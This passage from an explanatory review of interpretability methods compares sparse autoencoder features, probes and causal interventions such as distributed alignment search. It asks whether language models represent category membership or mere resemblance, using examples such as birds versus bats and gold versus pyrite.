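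In real models, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it by comparing the directions of an autoencoder's features, because mixtures overlap with one another more than correct features do. In the simulation, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, small sets of features did best as classifiers at the L0 chosen with this method. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. This evidence is indirect, but a researcher who finds a stereotype-like feature should at least check whether it remains when more features can fire.

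### Comparing features with annotated birds

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with people's annotations of bird photographs. The photographs came from the CUB dataset, which labels each one for 312 attributes, such as upperpart colour or bill shape. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they found the feature with the highest F1 score, counting a feature as present whenever it was active at all.

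They also tried combining up to three features, counting the attribute as present if any of them fired. For example, several features might together cover "striped belly" even if no single feature matched it. These combinations consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. But with CLIP, all the autoencoders scored well below linear probes trained on the attribute labels, so CLIP's activations contained information that the features didn't isolate.

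Larger dictionaries contain more features that match an attribute by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, one type of autoencoder could combine up to ten features for each object. It scored 0.34 above this baseline with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. Scores for the bird attributes were notably lower. Klotz and colleagues think this is because the COCO categories are broader and easier to tell apart.

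For "cone-shaped bill" and "brown upperparts", the four images that most strongly activated each matched feature all had the attribute. For "purple underparts", none of the four did, probably because very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds were orange underneath instead. The label "sports ball" alone would not lead someone to expect that the best-matching feature in COCO fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, one with no visible ball.

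These failures to detect parts of a description don't show whether a feature tracks a species. They also can't show whether it tracks birds, because every photograph in CUB is of a bird. Purple underparts may help people recognize a species, but an individual without them can still belong to it. A model that represented only what each species usually looks like could still score perfectly on all 312 attributes. To test membership with the same photographs, one could match features to species labels and then look separately at birds with unusual plumage. Female cardinals, for instance, are mostly brown, and male summer tanagers, which are red all over, look more like male cardinals than female cardinals do.

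Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one. If a feature really detects spots, it should switch on when spots appear and off when they disappear. They made 2,933 such pairs and scored the matched features as follows:

$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features for the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change in the features for the removed attribute. Both are between −1 and 1 because each feature is counted only as on or off.

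For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but did much worse on the edited photographs. Their features apparently responded to things that accompany the attributes. But the edits were imperfect. Features for attributes that should have stayed the same changed in about 21 percent of cases, and the researchers estimate roughly 10 percent of the pairs they hadn't checked by hand were faulty.

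Edits like these could help show whether a feature tracks membership in a species or only resemblance to it. A feature for a species should keep firing if an edit changes only the colour of the bird's breast, because painting a cardinal brown doesn't change its species. But the edited image may no longer contain enough information to identify the bird, so a feature that stops firing hasn't necessarily failed.

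### The most reliable activations

One response to unreliable features is to trust them only when they fire strongly. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) provides some support for this, mostly from concept vectors trained on labelled data. The researchers scored each token in a text, or each patch of an image, along a concept vector. Most tokens that belonged to a concept scored no higher than tokens that didn't. Even at the best layers, only about 40 percent of the concept's tokens scored higher than 98 percent of unrelated tokens. But a small group scored far higher, and these reliably indicated that the concept was present.

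Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. They analyse an attention head, one of the units that does this, that both looks for a concept and writes more of it. In their simplified model, the head changes the score $s_i$ of token $i$ to

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. A token that already has a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more than a token with a low score. If only a few tokens start with high scores, they pull away from the rest over several layers.

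The researchers then tested a simple rule that counts a concept as present if the highest-scoring token is above a threshold. The table compares the rule's F1 scores with those of two alternatives on four datasets, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct.

| Dataset | Highest-scoring token | Average over tokens | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects in photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
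| OpenSurfaces (surfaces in photographs) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Most of these supervised concept vectors detected concepts best when the threshold was so high that only 5 to 10 percent of the tokens belonging to the concept exceeded it. Sparse autoencoder features were also competitive at detecting concepts, but the choice of threshold made little difference to their performance. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this is because the autoencoder has already removed most of the weak activations.

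The ignored 90 percent are tokens, such as patches of a car, and a single high-scoring patch is enough to detect the whole car. The result therefore doesn't show that missing 90 percent of cars would be harmless. An F1 score of 0.83 also allows for many errors, which could be concentrated among atypical members and lookalikes. In the invented bird example, a higher threshold might exclude the bats and raise precision, but it could also exclude the few penguins that the feature had detected.

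### What features can find that probes can't

Despite these problems, features can reveal groupings that researchers didn't choose in advance, which probes can't. A probe for gold can only provide information about gold, because the researcher has already decided which examples count. A sparse autoencoder might produce a feature that fires on gold, pyrite and polished brass. Researchers would probably not have trained a probe for that group, and finding it would suggest that shine and colour are important to how the model organizes metals.

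Peng and colleagues describe an unexpected grouping in a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature fired on texts about mathematical transformations and electrical transformers, and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. Both are robots from the Transformers franchise, but the question doesn't contain the word "transform". The texts share a name, or an association with one, rather than a kind of thing. Someone testing a probe for electrical transformers probably wouldn't think to include cartoon robots as lookalikes.

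The model may not group these things together, though. In the dictionary of 131,072 features, the franchise and the electrical devices had separate features, so the smaller dictionary probably caused the mixture. A grouping is more convincing if it persists across dictionaries. About 70 percent of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had close matches in every larger one.

Features can also show how categories are nested. Peng and colleagues checked which features fire only when another does, and found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features in their largest dictionary for one of the models. Some of these pairs form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A researcher could look at such a chain for birds and see whether penguins fall under "birds", "sea animals" or both, without suggesting any of these categories beforehand.

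The advantage shrinks when a researcher starts with a category and searches thousands of features for the best match, because some will match by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested whether 512 features of a very small language model were connected with the sentiment of film reviews. He compared each feature with an artificial decoy that had similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the sentiment labels. 129 features passed, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10 percent. Enkhbayar concludes that the rest are noise or spurious, but some may have had a real connection too weak for the test to detect.

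If absorption has removed penguins from the bird feature, combining it with the penguin feature restores them, and adding features for ostriches and kiwis restores those too. Each addition raises recall but makes the combination more like a list of memorized species. As with probes, a fair test would choose the combination using some species and test it on others. If the combination still recognized flightless birds and rejected bats from species not used to choose it, that would be much better evidence of a feature for birds than any set of top examples.

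## Interventions that test which information the model uses

To find out whether a model relies on the information that a probe or a sparse feature detects, researchers change the model's activations and see whether its output changes.

### Three conditions for a representation

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes carrying information about something from representing it, which also requires the rest of the system to use that information. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns a similar idea into tests for neural networks. She proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property, intended as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

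| Condition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs | A probe separates gold from other materials |
| The model uses the information | Removing it, and nothing else, makes the output worse | The model gets worse at identifying gold |
| The activations can misrepresent the property | Correcting the information makes a wrong output better | The model stops calling a lump of pyrite gold |

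Harding's example of the third condition is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to indicate a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers read an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Suppose an intervention $a$ changes the activation $h$ to $a(h)$. To count as removing information about a property $Z$, it must make every successful and plausible probe $g_Z$ less certain:

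$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big)>H\big(g_Z(h)\big)$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty of the probe's prediction. It must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property $Y$ almost unchanged:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big)\approx 0$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Harding calls this second requirement the control condition. Researchers can only approximate it, because they can't train probes for every property.

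The control condition matters most for stereotypes. Suppose a model says that a lump of pyrite is gold, and lowering its supposed "gold" state fixes the mistake. If the change also removed information about colour and shine, the state may have correctly represented shiny yellow metal, and the model may have used that information to answer a question about gold. Harding accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other. It may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

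*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a similar account but leaves out the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain why a system succeeds or fails. But a test for stereotypes can hardly work without the idea of error. For example, a high response to pyrite is a mistake if the state represents gold, but correct if it represents shiny yellow metal.

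### Erasure, steering and interchange

Erasure removes an activation's component along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

The toy model described earlier outputs "bird" whenever an activation scores above 1.5 along direction A. Erasing direction B changes the robin's activation from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 0) but doesn't change the model's answer for any animal. Erasing A makes every score along A 0, so the model never outputs "bird". These results show that the model relies on A and does not use the membership information in B.

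In a real model, a researcher doesn't know the directions A and B and has to erase a direction found by a probe. The probe trained on the robin and the trout found the direction (2, 0.75, 6), which is mostly B with a little of A. Erasing it lowers the robin's score along A from 2.0 to 0.99, so the model stops calling the robin a bird. This happens because the erasure damaged the resemblance information, but the researcher might conclude that the model had been using membership. Harding's control condition is meant to rule out this mistake.

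A common method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe to detect a property, erases the information the probe uses, and repeats this until new linear probes fail. Harding points out that non-linear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and that the method doesn't protect information about other properties. Comparing the result with that of erasing a random subspace of the same size helps, but it doesn't show that the erasure affected only the intended property.

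Steering adds to an activation instead of removing something from it:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the step. If moving along a "bird" direction makes a model more likely to say "bird", its output is sensitive to that direction. But a large step can produce an activation unlike any that ordinary text produces, and the model may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to birds. Researchers therefore also try steps of the same size in random directions.

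In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two real inputs, the source and the base, and copies part of the source's activation into the base's. With the robin as the source and the trout as the base, swapping only the component along B changes the trout's activation to (0, 0.25, 3), and the toy model still classifies the trout as "not a bird". Swapping only the component along A instead raises the trout's score from 0.2 to 2.0, and the model classifies it as a bird.

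Harding notes that this method assumes the source's activation represents the property correctly. If the model has misclassified the source as a bird, even a perfectly accurate swap will transfer the error.

### Changing the text instead of the activation

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* that researchers who alter an activation directly often can't be sure they have changed only the intended property. The paper's algorithm changes the text instead, and the model computes the new activation from it. The algorithm switches the gender of a noun in a Spanish sentence, along with the articles and adjectives that agree with it, and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "La programadora talentosa". A native speaker found that the algorithm had handled 73 of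 100 sampled sentences correctly.

Probes on whole-sentence activations predicted gender with over 90 percent accuracy on the original sentences. When Amini and colleagues added the edited sentences to the data, accuracy fell to around 60 percent. The original probes had probably relied on other words in the sentence. For example, a sentence about giving birth nearly always has a feminine subject, but one of the edited sentences has a man giving birth to six babies.

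Amini and colleagues also used the edits to check steering. They averaged the differences in activations across the sentence pairs and shifted the activation for a hidden noun by this average. The shift reduced the gap between the model's predictions for the original and edited sentences by more than half, so a single direction captured much, but not all, of the effect of a real change in gender.

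This method needs words that can take either value of the property. Amini and colleagues had to leave out nouns like "puente" (bridge), which is always masculine. Species names have the same problem, because a penguin is always a bird. Descriptions of individuals, such as the lump under the hammer, are easier to edit, but the edit also changes whether the text describes something brittle or malleable. To separate gold from malleability, a researcher could use different clues in different pairs, such as the hammer in one and the colour of the streak in another, and test whether the state responds to all of them.

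### Distributed alignment search

A model may store a property along some direction that doesn't line up with any single number in its activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a direction, or a set of them, by testing which swaps have the effect that a hypothesis predicts.

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal graph. For example, whether robins have a property might depend on whether birds have it and whether a robin is a kind of bird.
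2. She chooses a layer and a token, and pairs up source and base inputs. For each pair, she works out what the answer to the base question should be if one part of the graph, such as "is a kind of", took its value from the source.
3. The method rotates both activations, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. It swaps some of the new coordinates, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the model.
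4. Training adjusts the rotation until the model's outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher tests the finished rotation on new pairs.

If $R$ is the rotation, the activation after the swap is

$$h'=R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot Rh_{\text{base}}+m\odot Rh_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $R^{\top}$ undoes the rotation. The result of the test is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer:

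$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{pairs with the predicted answer after the swap}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the source and base inputs require the same answer in half of the pairs, an intervention that does nothing will score about 50 percent.

### The "daxable" experiment

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used DAS to test whether models rely on category membership or similarity. They asked the models questions like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models couldn't have learned from training which animals are daxable.

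The questions paired 44 broad categories, such as birds and tools, with 1,281 narrower ones, such as robins and shovels. In 2,016 pairs, the narrower category was a kind of the broad one, and in another 2,016 it wasn't. For each broad category, half of the non-members were those most similar to it, and the other half were the least similar.

Rodriguez and colleagues built two versions of the dataset with different measures of similarity. The first measure came from human judgments about which of three things was the odd one out. On this measure, a bee was closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin was (0.82). The second came from word-sense embeddings, which reflect the contexts in which a word is used with a particular meaning. On this measure, a headlight was close to "vehicle" (0.82). The first measure is nearer to Putnam's idea of a stereotype, because a headlight is associated with vehicles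 but doesn't look like one.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The examples below are from Gemma 2 9B, and similarity is based on human judgments. The last column is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

| If garden tools are daxable, are these? | Similarity to "garden tool" | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
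| Shovels (similar member) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses (less similar member) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears (similar non-member) | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham (dissimilar non-member) | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Both membership and similarity seem to matter, in this example and across the whole dataset. The models were right 79 to 90 percent of the time, but their preference for "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was based on human judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was based on word senses. Comparing hose with ham doesn't cleanly measure the effect of membership, because a hose is also far more similar to a garden tool than ham is.

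Next, Rodriguez and colleagues used DAS to look for the part of the activation that represents "is a kind of". They trained it on 3,000 questions from all four cells and tested it on about a thousand others. They also tested the learned rotation on only the cases where membership and similarity conflict, such as hoses and spears.

| Model | Similarity measure | Model's own accuracy | IIA, all four cells | IIA, conflicting cases |
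|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Human judgments | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | Human judgments | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | Human judgments | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Human judgments | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Word senses | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | Word senses | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Word senses | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Word senses | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

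These are the best scores over all the layers and tokens tested. The swaps worked well at the last token of the second category's name (for example, "robins") in the middle layers, and at the end of the question in later layers. They worked poorly at the first category's name.

In another version of the experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues trained DAS only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, where membership and similarity agree, and then tested it on the conflicting cases. They report a substantial drop for every model. With human similarity judgments, Mistral's best score fell from 0.91 on new cases like those in training to 0.68 on the conflicting ones, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.95 to 0.86. Gemma's 0.86 is odd because the rotation trained on all four cells scored at most 0.67 on the conflicting cases, even though it was trained on such cases.

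### Explaining the drop

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models' representations. If they are right, the part of the activation that determines the answer mixes the two, and even a search trained on all four cells can't isolate membership.

A simpler explanation is that the models make more mistakes on the conflicting cases. IIA counts a swap as successful if the output matches the correct label for the source, rather than the model's own answer. Gemma 2 9B is slightly more likely to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether spears are daxable given that garden tools are. A swap that accurately transferred this answer to another question would make the model answer "yes" there too, and would count as a failure because the correct label is "no".

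The model's own errors could account for the whole drop. With human similarity judgments, 347 of the 1,018 test questions were conflicting cases. Llama 3 8B was right on 79 percent of all questions. If it was right on 87 percent of the other, easier questions, it was right on only about 64 percent of the conflicting ones, close to its IIA of 0.63. The 87 percent is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the model's answers correlated strongly with similarity. A better test would use only sources and bases that the model had classified correctly. If the IIA still fell on the conflicting cases, the model's own errors could not explain the drop.

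The search could also be finding a structure that the model doesn't normally use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) mentions a concern from Makelov and colleagues (2023) that changing a subspace can affect the output through a different pathway from the one the researcher intended.

The toy model can illustrate this if every activation has a fourth number that is 0 for all ordinary inputs, and the model outputs "bird" when this number plus the score along A exceeds 1.5. The model still classifies all ordinary animals by resemblance. Suppose that DAS finds the direction halfway between the third and fourth numbers. Swapping along it from the robin to the trout raises the trout's fourth number from 0 to 3, and the model classifies the trout as a bird. Of the 12 possible swaps between two different animals, 10 produce the output that the membership hypothesis predicts, so the IIA is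 83 percent even though the model does not use membership.

To test how much the search could achieve this way, Rodriguez and colleagues ran a control that replaced "yes" with "chart" and "no" with "view". These words are unrelated to the question, so a high score would suggest that the search can create an effect of its own. The control always scored lower than the main experiment, but not always by much. For Gemma 2 9B with human similarity judgments, the control's best score was 0.79, compared with 0.85 in the main experiment. But these scores only compare the probabilities of the two words, and the control swaps never made "chart" or "view" the most likely output. In the main experiment, counting only the most likely output made little difference to the scores in most settings. The real swaps therefore had a much stronger effect than the small gap in scores suggests.

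Another experiment provides some evidence that the subspace contains more than similarity. Both similarity measures give two categories the same score in either order, but order matters for "is a kind of", since a robin is a kind of bird and not the other way round. Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had changed "no" to "yes" and reversed the order of the categories in both questions. In Gemma 2 9B, swaps at the last token of the second category's name still produced "yes" only 7 to 8 percent of the time, as expected if the subspace represents "is a kind of". In Gemma 2 2B, they did so 71 to 77 percent of the time, but this fell to 22 to 27 percent when the question was worded differently.

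### What people do with the same questions

People also use similarity in tasks like this. Rodriguez and colleagues describe experiments that the psychologist Steven Sloman published in 1998. People were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds. Sloman concluded that people might compare categories by similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

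Sloman didn't ask about non-members, such as whether bats share a property of birds. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that membership might determine whether people extend a property, and similarity how confidently they do so. The models' average answers roughly fit this pattern. They mostly leaned toward "yes" for members and "no" for non-members, and similarity affected how strongly they leaned.

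Being less confident about penguins also may not be a mistake. "Birds are daxable" can be true with exceptions, as "birds fly" is, and a penguin is more likely to be an exception than a robin. A model could therefore classify penguins as birds and still reasonably be less confident that they are daxable. To test membership more directly, researchers could use the premise that *every* bird is daxable, or ask whether a penguin is a bird.

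Most of the categories aren't natural kinds. Food, tools, clothing and containers supply 645 of the 2,016 pairs of categories and members, while animals, mammals, plants, birds and insects together supply 357. The published scores combine all 44 categories. A model might separate birds from lookalikes very well and still do badly on questions such as whether a spear is a garden tool, where membership depends partly on how people use the object.

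### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Laubrock compared what probes could detect in a model's activations with the model's answers. He used six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo families, and their post-trained versions. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and act as an assistant.

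One of his tasks used statements about which country a city is in. It separates truth from association much as a four-cell test separates membership from resemblance.

| | City and country go together | City and country don't |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Bokaro is in India | Bokaro is not in China |
| **False** | Bokaro is not in India | Bokaro is in China |

Laubrock measured performance with $d'$, which is 0 if a model can't tell true statements from false ones, and negative if it tends to rate the false ones as more likely to be true. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest possible value is 4.54. Probes reached this maximum on the negated statements in all six base models, but the answers of the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models scored only 0.80 and −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training in which the model imitates example conversations, the two models' answers scored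 3.36 and 4.54.

Laubrock concludes that these base models represented whether the statements were true but didn't use this information in their answers. But the probe results don't establish that, because he trained and tested these probes only on negated statements. A negated statement here is true exactly when the city and country don't go together, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting association and reversing the answer.

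Laubrock's other results suggest that this may be what happened. A probe he trained on the affirmative statements and applied to the negated ones scored −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. As he says, it was evidently tracking whether the city and country belong together. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus, so the fine-tuned Apertus model in particular seems to have a direction that tracks truth across both kinds of statement. Training a single probe on all four cells would show whether the base models had such a direction too.

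Laubrock used interchange interventions to help find where fine-tuning had made a difference, running the base and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same statement and copying activations from one into the other. Halfway through the network, copying only the activations for the tokens after the statement was enough to correct the base models' answers. On a subset of the statements, this raised OLMo 2's score from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15.

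This fits the idea that fine-tuning changed how the models used information they already had, but by that layer, the later tokens had already collected information from the statement. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement, so fine-tuning had evidently changed how that model represented a negated statement, as well as how it used the representation. Apertus showed much less of this effect.

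In Laubrock's main task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles, while the models' own answers were often near or below chance. But a simple classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. Probes trained on newspaper articles also tended to label human-written chat messages as AI-written and AI-written ones as human. They had learned what AI-written news looks like, and there was no single direction for AI authorship.

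Laubrock also trained a model on a stereotype. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news article. In one version, the labels were correct. In another, the more formal articles were labeled "AI" regardless of who wrote them. In a third, the labels were random. The table shows the $d'$ of the models' answers on other texts.

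| Texts | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

The stereotype helped with the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal. In the newspaper articles and chat messages, the AI texts were less formal, and the stereotype led to lower scores than random labels did, but the differences were too small to be reliable. Even the correct labels made the model do worse on chat messages, because the signs of AI authorship in news were misleading there. The model's answers to individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news.

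All three kinds of training barely changed the information that probes could detect. For chat messages, the probes' $d'$ was 1.42 in the base model and between 1.32 and 1.45 after training. A model's answers can therefore start or stop following a stereotype while its probe scores stay nearly the same. Further training could change which information a model uses, so a result about this applies only to the version tested.

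## Natural kinds as test cases in text, images and biological data

Laubrock could use a map to check which of his statements about cities were true. Natural kinds often allow a similar check, but only some have enough atypical members and convincing lookalikes for a four-cell test.

### Choosing a kind

The record of which items belong to a kind should not depend on how they look or on another language model's opinion. Gold and birds both meet this condition, and the table shows the four cells for them.

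| | Birds | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical members | Robin, sparrow, finch | Nugget, bar, coin |
| Atypical members | Penguin, kiwi, ostrich | Gold vapour, a red suspension of tiny gold particles in water |
| Lookalikes | Bat, hummingbird hawk-moth | Pyrite, polished brass |
| Dissimilar non-members | Trout, earthworm | Coal, chalk |
| Record of membership | Descent, inferred from DNA and anatomy | 79 protons in each atom |

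Birds and gold have opposite weaknesses as test cases. Many birds are atypical, but few other living animals look much like a sparrow. A bat, for example, has fur and no beak. The hawk-moth is a better lookalike, because it hovers at flowers and people mistake it for a hummingbird, but a hummingbird is an unusual bird. Gold has excellent lookalikes, but people seldom write about its atypical forms, so a model may do badly on them simply because it has read little about them.

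Names can also confound the test, because "gold vapour" contains the right answer and "fool's gold" contains the wrong one. A description of the red liquid would have to omit the word "gold" but include facts that identify the suspended metal, such as its density and melting point. Purity also matters, since a quarter of an 18-carat gold ring is other metals.

Other kinds also lack some useful test cases. Slow worms, which are legless lizards, are good lookalikes for snakes, but nearly every snake looks like a snake. Mammals include atypical members such as whales, bats and platypuses, but no non-mammal looks much like a cow. It therefore makes sense to test several kinds and report each one separately, because a good average could hide a failure on gold.

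### Changing an animal's appearance

In a story the psychologist Frank Keil published in 1989, doctors shave off some of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. The animal then looks just like a skunk. Asked which of the two it is, people judge that it is still a raccoon, as Musker and Pavlick (2023) note in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*. The altered animal is both an atypical raccoon and a skunk lookalike, so one story covers both cases in which category membership and resemblance disagree.

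Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, gave this story to GPT-4, which answered that the animal was still a raccoon. They also gave it Keil's story in which doctors saw off a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. GPT-4 accepted that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. The second story is a useful check because a model that always kept the first name it read would get the raccoon right but would answer "coffeepot" here. Both of GPT-4's answers are sensible, since surgery can't change an animal's ancestry, but almost anything that people use to feed birds can be a bird feeder.

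However, these are single answers from an old model to famous stories, and Han and colleagues warn that such questions are especially likely to have appeared in its training data. Another of their examples suggests that GPT-4 sometimes relied on kinds too much. Asked whether vampire bats or ladybugs are the better guide to how fast mosquitoes travel after eating, GPT-4 chose ladybugs because they are insects too. People tend to choose vampire bats, presumably because bats and mosquitoes both fill up on blood.

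Outsiders can't examine GPT-4's activations, but a researcher could run Keil's test on an open model. She could write two stories that end with the same black, striped, smelly animal. In one the animal was born that way, and in the other doctors altered it. An internal state that follows appearance should respond equally at the end of both stories, while one that represents skunks should respond less after the surgery. The second story should describe the original animal without naming it, because the word "raccoon" could lower the response on its own. A less famous pair than the raccoon and skunk would also be better.

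Musker and Pavlick's own experiments used only artifacts: mops, pencils and whistles. In the normal mop scenario, Jane wants to wipe up water, so she makes an object from thick cloth and a stick, and John later wipes up a spill with it. Other versions change one thing, such as Jane's reason for making the object, its physical structure or how John uses it. People and GPT-4 both judged "mop" least appropriate as a name when the structure changed. Across all the questions, including those about the object's function and whether it would work, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. GPT-3's correlated at 0.67 on the same scale, although it did better with yes-or-no answers.

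Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude from this that GPT-4 processes the scenarios as people do. The result also shows why artifacts are poor items for testing stereotypes. If something has the structure of a mop and soaks up water, it is hard to argue that it only looks like a mop.

### Properties that belong to a kind

Sentences like "tigers are striped" and "birds can fly" are generics, which describe a kind without specifying how many of its members fit the description. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues explain in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that generics can be true despite exceptions such as penguins. A stereotype in Putnam's sense is roughly a set of generics that speakers have to know, so how a model treats generics is evidence about its stereotypes.

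How common a property is doesn't settle whether people accept the generic. They accept "lions have manes" but not "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a rule that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

$$A=-1.81+0.04P+1.16C-0.01(P\times C)$$

$A$ is how acceptable the generic is, from −3 to 3. $P$ is prevalence, the estimated chance (from 0 to 100) that a member of the kind has the property. $C$ is cue validity, or how strongly the property suggests that something belongs to this kind rather than a similar one, also from −3 to 3. For a property with a prevalence of 30, the rule gives an $A$ of 1.11 if cue validity is 2, so people should accept the generic, and −1.47 if cue validity is −1, so they should reject it.

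Some common properties also seem to belong to a kind in a way that other common properties don't. Airplanes have wings because they are airplanes. They have passengers too, but being an airplane doesn't explain that nearly as well. Psychologists call properties like having wings principled and properties like having passengers statistical. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models can learn the difference from text. The models are old because the work dates from a 2024 conference.

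Hu and colleagues wrote 208 generics and had 84 people rate them from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). The raters also judged versions that explained the property by membership in the kind.

| Statement | On its own | With "because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a model could seem to know the difference when it had only learned what is common. To check this, one can predict the type of property from the model's score and from prevalence together. In simplified form:

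$$\text{type}=b_0+b_1\times\text{score}+b_2\times\text{prevalence}$$

If the score reflects only prevalence, $b_1$ should be close to 0. The statistic $t$ is the estimate of $b_1$ divided by its standard error, and a $t$ above about 2 would be unlikely if the true $b_1$ were 0.

For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the score was the cosine similarity between the activations for the kind ("airplanes") and the property ("have wings"). Similarities were higher for principled properties, but this difference largely disappeared once Hu and colleagues controlled for prevalence. The distinction barely persisted in GPT-3.5 ($t=2.05$) but was clear in GPT-4 ($t=5.18$).

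This doesn't show that GPT-4 represents kinds better than BERT does, because Hu and colleagues measured the two in different ways. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate sentences such as "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings", but didn't prompt the older models for ratings. A probe might have found the distinction in BERT's activations, and GPT-4's activations might fail the cosine test. Han and colleagues give a reason to take these possibilities seriously. They found that GPT-3.5's answers to prompts predicted how similar people find pairs of animals or vehicles more accurately than cosine similarities from GPT-3's embeddings did. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is easier to interpret, since both models answered the same prompts.

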